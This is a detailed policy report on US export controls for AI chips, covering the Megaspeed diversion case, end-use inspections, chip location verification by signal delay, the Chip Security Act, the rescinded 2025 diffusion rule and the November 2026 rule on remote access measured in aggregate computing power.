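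None of this settles where Megaspeed's chips are. Prosecutors have subpoenaed NVIDIA but are treating it as a witness rather than the focus of their cases, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to know why the Commerce Department took so long to blacklist Megaspeed. The White House says Trump has complete confidence in Lutnick.

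### How an end-use check works for chips

BIS posts officers at some US embassies and consulates mainly to check exports. Other embassy staff and agents travelling from the United States also carry out some checks. They all need the host government's cooperation, and in the Megaspeed case they went with the local police.

BIS can't visit every buyer, so it picks sites where the goods are sensitive, the buyer is unfamiliar or something looks wrong. With Megaspeed, suspicious activity led to a request for NVIDIA's records, and the visit followed a month later.

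Inside a data centre, an inspector can verify several things:

- **Number.** NVIDIA sells GB300s in racks of 72, so 17,544 chips would fill about 240 racks. An inspector can count those in a morning.
- **Identity.** Servers carry serial numbers, and each chip has an electronic identity that software can read while the server is running. The inspector can compare both with the seller's records.
- **Customers.** The operator can show contracts and records of who logs in, though these may name only a reseller or a subsidiary.

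The inspector can check a random sample of serial numbers instead of reading every one. Suppose the records list 10,000 chips and 500 of them, or 5%, are missing. The chance that 60 randomly chosen chips are all present is about 0.95^60, or 5%, so a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Detecting a 1% gap with the same confidence takes a sample of about 300, which an inspector can still manage in a day.

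The calculation works only if the list is complete and the inspector chooses the sample, which is why NVIDIA's reported 50,000-chip error is serious. A visit also shows only where the chips are on one day, not what they are used for.

BIS has few people to carry out end-use checks. It reported a record of more than 1,500 checks worldwide in 2023, but they covered every kind of export it controls. It has had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, with just one for Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer's region includes Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, the three countries where BIS has now listed Megaspeed companies.

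A single chip buyer can strain a system of end-use checks. NVIDIA's account of Megaspeed's hardware alone involved eight data centre operators and several warehouses. In 1998, Congress tried requiring a visit to every powerful computer, and the Commerce Department soon fell behind on the visits.

### How many chips reach China

In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimates rely on incomplete evidence, such as press reports about individual deals, because nobody can observe the whole trade.

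The range is very wide, and its low and high ends would justify different policies. If the true figure was 10,000, smuggling supplied about as many chips as ByteDance received in its first large H200 delivery. If it was 300,000, smuggling supplied more than the 200,000 AI chips that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. The estimate covers only 2024, before NVIDIA was selling GB300s in quantity. Smuggling may have grown since then with demand or shrunk with enforcement, and a chip count misses any computing power gained by moving to faster models.

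Criminal cases give a rough minimum for what prosecutors think they can prove. According to the Department of Justice, the Trump administration has charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth "billions of dollars". At the price of Megaspeed's GB300s, $2 billion would buy about 44,000 chips. These are charges, not convictions, and some of the money may have paid for other server parts, but the cases make it hard to argue that smuggling is rare.

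Purchase records in China are another source. As her headline indicates, Yang found records of blacklisted Chinese universities obtaining NVIDIA chips. Such records can show that particular buyers got chips, but they are less useful for estimating the total, since buyers who want to stay hidden have no reason to publish theirs.

The Megaspeed figures should be left out of any estimate for now. The 50,000 chips missing from NVIDIA's count would equal more than a third of the median estimate for 2024 if they had all gone to China, but would add nothing if they are all in Malaysian warehouses.

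### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that chips could help to prove where they are. The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
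3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore. The server messages the chip and receives a reply after 8 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 800 kilometres away if the signal travels by fibre. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. Even if the signal travels part of the way by radio, which is about 50% faster than fibre, the chip is at most 1,200 kilometres away.

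A slow reply proves much less. A reply that takes 25 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 2,500 kilometres of the server, so it could be in Hainan, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. The server can repeat the request and use the fastest reply, since congestion and signing time only make the chip seem further away. A second server on another side of the chip narrows the area further.

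The method can only narrow a chip's location to a region. It can't distinguish one building in Kuala Lumpur from another, but export rules depend mainly on the country. BIS could also use the results to decide where to send inspectors, starting with sites where many chips have stopped responding. Those chips may be broken, switched off or somewhere they shouldn't be.

### The Chip Security Act

Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced a House version the same month with Democratic support. As introduced, the bill would require location verification on controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Companies would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was not at its authorised location or that someone had tampered with it. The government would also have to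 study whether to require further security features.

NVIDIA has argued that hidden access or remote "kill switches" in chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. Supporters reply that a location check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a number and the server can't read the customer's data or turn anything off. That is a good answer for the location check alone, but it is less reassuring about the study of further features, which could lead to a requirement for remote control. The secret signing keys also need strong protection, because the signature connects a reply to a particular chip.

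Another objection is cost. Designing a new chip takes years, so 180 days would be far too short if the hardware had to change, but it may not have to. NVIDIA's chips since the H100 already contain keys for proving their identity, which customers use to protect sensitive data. In December 2025, NVIDIA said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. The remaining costs, mostly for running the reference servers, updating chips already in use and following up false alarms, are small compared with the price of a $45,000 chip.

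The trust objection is harder to answer. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, and the company denied that its chips had back doors. A data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf might also dislike having its hardware report to a server controlled by an American company or agency. NVIDIA could publish the software so that customers can see exactly what it sends, and a neutral organisation could run the servers. Supporters add that verified chips could get licences more easily, which would compensate honest buyers. Buyers who still object would have trouble finding equally good chips elsewhere, at least while Huawei's output is so far behind.

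If Megaspeed's GB300s had supported location checks in 2025, investigators could have tested within hours whether the chips were in Malaysia, instead of depending on NVIDIA's warehouse visits. They would still have needed Megaspeed's customer records to find out who was using the chips, because a location check on a chip in Malaysia gives the same result whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai.

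## Limits on total computing power: the 2025 diffusion rule and the November 2026 data centre rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could usually rent them in Malaysia without anyone breaking US export rules. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is measured in aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' TPP. BIS had set limits of this kind once before, in a worldwide rule from January 2025 that it never enforced.

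### Why count the total

A limit on each chip works well only if a buyer can't make up for weaker chips by using more of them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a review of the Biden administration's controls, finds that the officials who wrote the October 2022 rule underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. Using more chips wastes money and electricity, but it works. Clusters of ordinary computers had undermined the MTOPS thresholds in much the same way.

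Adding up the TPP removes that advantage on paper. A thousand H100s have a total of 15.8 million TPP, and so do about 3,165 A100s. The A100s would still be worse for training a large model, because more chips have to exchange more results. Aggregate TPP therefore overstates what a cluster of weak chips can do.

The other reason for counting totals is to leave small buyers alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) argued that training the most advanced models takes large clusters, and that leading developers were increasing their computing power several times over each year. A hospital with a few dozen chips could not train such a model. If the danger comes from large clusters, officials can concentrate on the buyers who might build one. BIS thought these clusters carried some risk of theft or diversion even in allied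 countries with good export controls.

### Tiers and national limits

The diffusion rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which determined how easily their buyers could get chips.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
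|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 destinations that BIS considered low-risk | An exception let many buyers import chips without a licence |
| 2 | All countries not in the other tiers | Licences available up to a national limit |
| 3 | China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Existing restrictions continued |

The limits for tier 2 were all in TPP. Dividing by 15,800 gives the number of H100s.

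| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Total for each country | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | About 1,700 |
| Single shipment under the exemption that required notice to BIS | 3.2 million | About 200 |

The national limit was cumulative and did not reset each year. Once licensed exports had used it up, BIS would presumptively deny further applications. The 17,544 chips that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia in November 2025 would have used about 80% of that country's limit.

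Large operators could avoid the national limit if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved them as "validated end users", meaning that officials had vetted their data centres in advance and the companies had accepted security conditions. According to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*, a company with national approval received its own allocation in the host country, and its chips no longer counted towards the country's total. Chips for companies with universal approval did not count either.

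The small-order exemption was for everyone else. According to JD Supra, buyers using it had to sign a certification and tell BIS when they reached the annual maximum.

### Objections, and a year without enforcement

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, asked the new Trump administration to rethink the rule. Its members would have lost sales, but several of its objections were about how the arithmetic would work.

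Every tier 2 country had the same limit. India and Luxembourg could each import the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, or about one for every 14 people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India. A single large cloud company could fill a country's limit, and companies that feared this would have a reason to apply early and ask for more than they needed. Replacements for broken chips could count as additions even though they would not increase the country's computing power.

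The association also warned that computing power could be counted twice. A wafer made in one country and packaged in another could count against both countries' limits, even though an unfinished wafer can't be used to train a model. A country with a big packaging industry might use up its limit without gaining any data centres. BIS had created an exception for manufacturing, but the association thought it was too narrow because it left out repairs.

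The rule also drew political objections, partly because Tier 2 included many NATO members, among them Poland and Czechia. The association thought BIS should have used its existing country groups, and argued that the limits would push customers towards Chinese suppliers such as Alibaba and Huawei. That argument was weak in the short run because Huawei could make few AI chips in 2025. It is stronger over a decade, because a government whose chip imports have been capped will look for a second supplier.

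In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Apparently without intending to, it also made it unclear which parts of older rules still applied, because the diffusion rule had taken over some of them, including the licence requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the decision left a loophole for about a year, until the Commerce Department issued guidance saying it would enforce the requirement for these subsidiaries. It is unclear how many chips the subsidiaries bought in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

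BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026. This removed the limits on countries and a control on the parameters of the most advanced AI models, which BIS had first listed in January 2025.

### Renting was not exporting

Even full enforcement of the chip rules would have left Chinese companies free to rent computing power. The law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to its export rules. BIS confirmed this in 2014. An export required hardware, software or technical information to cross a border. A customer in Shanghai who sends a job to a computer in Singapore and gets back the results receives none of these, provided the customer can't download controlled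 software.

The position made sense in 2009, when companies probably rented server time to host websites. By 2026 it was an awkward exception to a policy of denying China advanced chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the hardware.

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access itself, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Wise expects that under the act cloud companies would have to check their customers more thoroughly and keep records of individual transactions (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

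The November rule takes a different legal route. It requires a licence for moving chips, and whether the requirement applies depends on who will use them remotely. Remote access does not itself count as an export, although several news reports described the rule that way. The approach is familiar to BIS, which has long restricted exports according to their end use. However, a chip that NVIDIA delivers to a data centre in Virginia has never been exported, so a Chinese company that rents it over the internet seems to fall outside the new control. The House bill is partly meant to cover computing power hosted in the United States.

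### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect the day it was published, before public comment. It replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, as an executive order requires. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text and told BIS to issue it, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

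Suppose a cloud company in Japan orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a developer in Shanghai. The developer would have access to 15.8 million TPP, which is above the limit of 12 million. The seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the plan. In US export law that word includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects sellers and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, because a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts the embargo list at more than 20 countries.

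BIS will review applications case by case, so the company might still get its licence. Under the 2022 chip rule, BIS started from a presumption of refusal.

If the company instead rents out 700 chips, the total is about 11.1 million TPP and the data centre control does not apply. If the Shanghai developer asked for another 100 chips a year later, the total would rise to 12.6 million and the Japanese company would need a licence, even though the chips had not moved. US rules can treat a new use of an item within a foreign country as a transfer, and Morrison Foerster point out that this applies whether or not the company took part in the original export. This considerably extends the idea of an export control, because the duty stays with the hardware for as long as anyone uses it.

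The limit applies to a single data centre or to the combined total of "linked" ones, so splitting the chips between two buildings does not necessarily avoid it. Data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers provide 15.8 million TPP in total, which is over the limit. If the sites were not linked, each would be under the limit with 7.9 million TPP.

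Companies also can't avoid the controls by putting the chips inside foreign-made machines. US export rules normally stop applying to a foreign product if the American share of its value is small enough, but companies can't use that exemption here. The Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines address the same tactic but leave more to officials' judgement.

Chinese companies can use any amount of computing power for one exempt type of work, "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. BIS does not consider these a comparable security threat. They use the same chips that train language models, so the exemption depends entirely on what the customer runs.

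### Services that already existed

Some data centres were already over the limit when BIS published the rule. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The wording is unusual because it puts the operator's next shipment at risk but doesn't plainly make carrying on a violation. One likely reason is that these chips left the factory before the rule existed and their use has not changed, so there is no new transfer to license. The risk of losing shipments could be enough to make a cloud company comply if it needs new chips every year or two, but a company that plans to run its present chips until they wear out has less to lose.

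BIS also made claims about whether past arrangements of this kind were legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could certainly offer a defence.

### From 760 chips to 83

The 12 million limit is equal to about 760 H100s (12 million ÷ 15,800), but the number is much smaller for newer chips.

| Chip | TPP | Chips within 12 million TPP |
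|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| H100 (2022) | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| A future chip four times as fast as the B200 | 144,000 | 83 |

At the B200's TPP, one of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks totals about 2.6 million, so four racks are within the limit and five exceed it. With the future chip in the last row, one rack would total 10.4 million and two would far exceed the limit.

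That future chip may arrive soon. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported in 2025 that the TPP of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold over two years, and that those members expected another doubling or tripling. It cited these figures to argue that the small-order exemption was already out of date.

Whether the falling count is a fault depends on what the limit is for. If BIS wants to restrict the training of capable models, it is not a fault, because 83 very fast chips can do about as much arithmetic as 760 H100s. For that purpose, a fixed limit becomes looser each year, since better training methods reduce the arithmetic needed to reach a given ability. But if BIS mainly wants to separate the largest developers from ordinary businesses, the same limit becomes stricter, because ordinary businesses also move to faster chips. In 2029, a Chinese airline that rents one rack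 for customer service could have to apply for a licence meant for AI laboratories.

### Five countries with their own licence requirement

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement is separate from the limit on renting, so a Malaysian company needs a licence for its H100s even if all its customers are Malaysian. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, which matters because smugglers can move to a sixth country faster than BIS can usually write a rule.

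Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt from this requirement as long as the supplier files monthly reports. Two data centres on the same street in Johor could face different rules if one has a parent company in Seattle and the other has one in Kuala Lumpur. The exemption is understandable, since a US parent is easier to investigate and punish, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. The American companies are still subject to the 12 million limit if they rent to Chinese customers.

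BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in US export rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no equivalent.

### Measuring a customer's share

An inspector can work out a data centre's total TPP by counting racks, but the rule depends on how much of that total goes to particular customers. Cloud companies often rent out computing power by the hour and move jobs between machines, so a customer may have no fixed set of chips.

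A data centre might have 5,000 H100s, of which its Chinese customers use 500 on average and 1,000 at the busiest time. That is 7.9 million TPP on average and 15.8 million at the peak. Morrison Foerster describe the control as applying when access exceeds the limit, which suggests that peak use counts. It is similarly unclear whether to add several customers together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies rent 100 H100s each, they have 15.8 million TPP together but only 1.6 million each. The firm's description suggests adding them together, while BIS's introduction refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. The firm considers the threshold and the aggregation method key issues for companies to raise before comments close on 19 January 2027.

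The simplest answer is to reserve certain racks for Chinese customers. An operator that sets aside four B200-type racks for them, and blocks their access to the rest, can show an inspector that it is within the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators of several sites consider this kind of separation. It costs money because idle chips in one group can't serve customers in the other.

Separate racks don't stop customers from hiding who they are. A reseller in Dubai can rent the chips and pass the access on to a company in Beijing, and the operator will see only the reseller's account. The rule covers indirect access, so this would be a violation if the operator had reason to know about it, but that would be hard to prove. The exemption for recommender systems adds to the difficulty, because the operator would have to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is,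 and many customers pay for a service on the understanding that the operator won't look.

### Too high or too low?

Twelve million TPP is small compared with the clusters that leading developers use, and only about 37% of the total for the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. But TPP measures speed, so a customer with a slower cluster can do the same training over a longer time. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which is about two months on its own cluster and would be roughly five months on 760 H100s. A Chinese company could therefore train a model like V3 on rented chips without taking the data centre over the limit, but training a leading model of late 2026 this way would be far too slow.

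A company could also rent from several places at once. Ten unlinked data centres, each just under the limit, would give it nearly 120 million TPP. That would not be much use for training one large model, which requires constant communication between chips, and if a provider connected the sites to allow this, they would probably count as linked. The arrangement would work better for running a finished model, because each copy can serve its own users independently. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thinks Chinese laboratories may adopt a similar division, moving their training to China and running their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's work.

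The control also covers only chips that meet the control list's description. An operator could presumably fill a data centre with graphics cards that fall just short of that description and rent them all to one Chinese company without a licence, however large the total. Limits on total computing power were supposed to prevent this old method of combining many weaker chips.

Chinese companies can already get far more computing power at home than the limit of 12 million TPP. ByteDance's delivery of 10,000 H200s in August 2026 came to about 158 million TPP, 13 times the limit. Under the test that Goodman and colleagues proposed for computers in 1995, a threshold so far below what a buyer can already obtain would be pointless, but the test fits AI chips less well because a developer with 10,000 chips still gains from renting another 10,000. The limit makes more sense as a trigger for review than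 as an estimate of what is dangerous, and it is low enough to catch any large contract.

That also means it will catch much ordinary business. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of the delayed contracts may go ahead if BIS grants licences, so the eventual loss could be much smaller. But the figure gives an idea of how much computing power Chinese companies had planned to rent.

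John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important step in keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands". China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures a day after the rule's release, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). As of early December, existing services still had more than two months to apply for licences. The number of licences BIS approves will matter at least as much as the limit it set.
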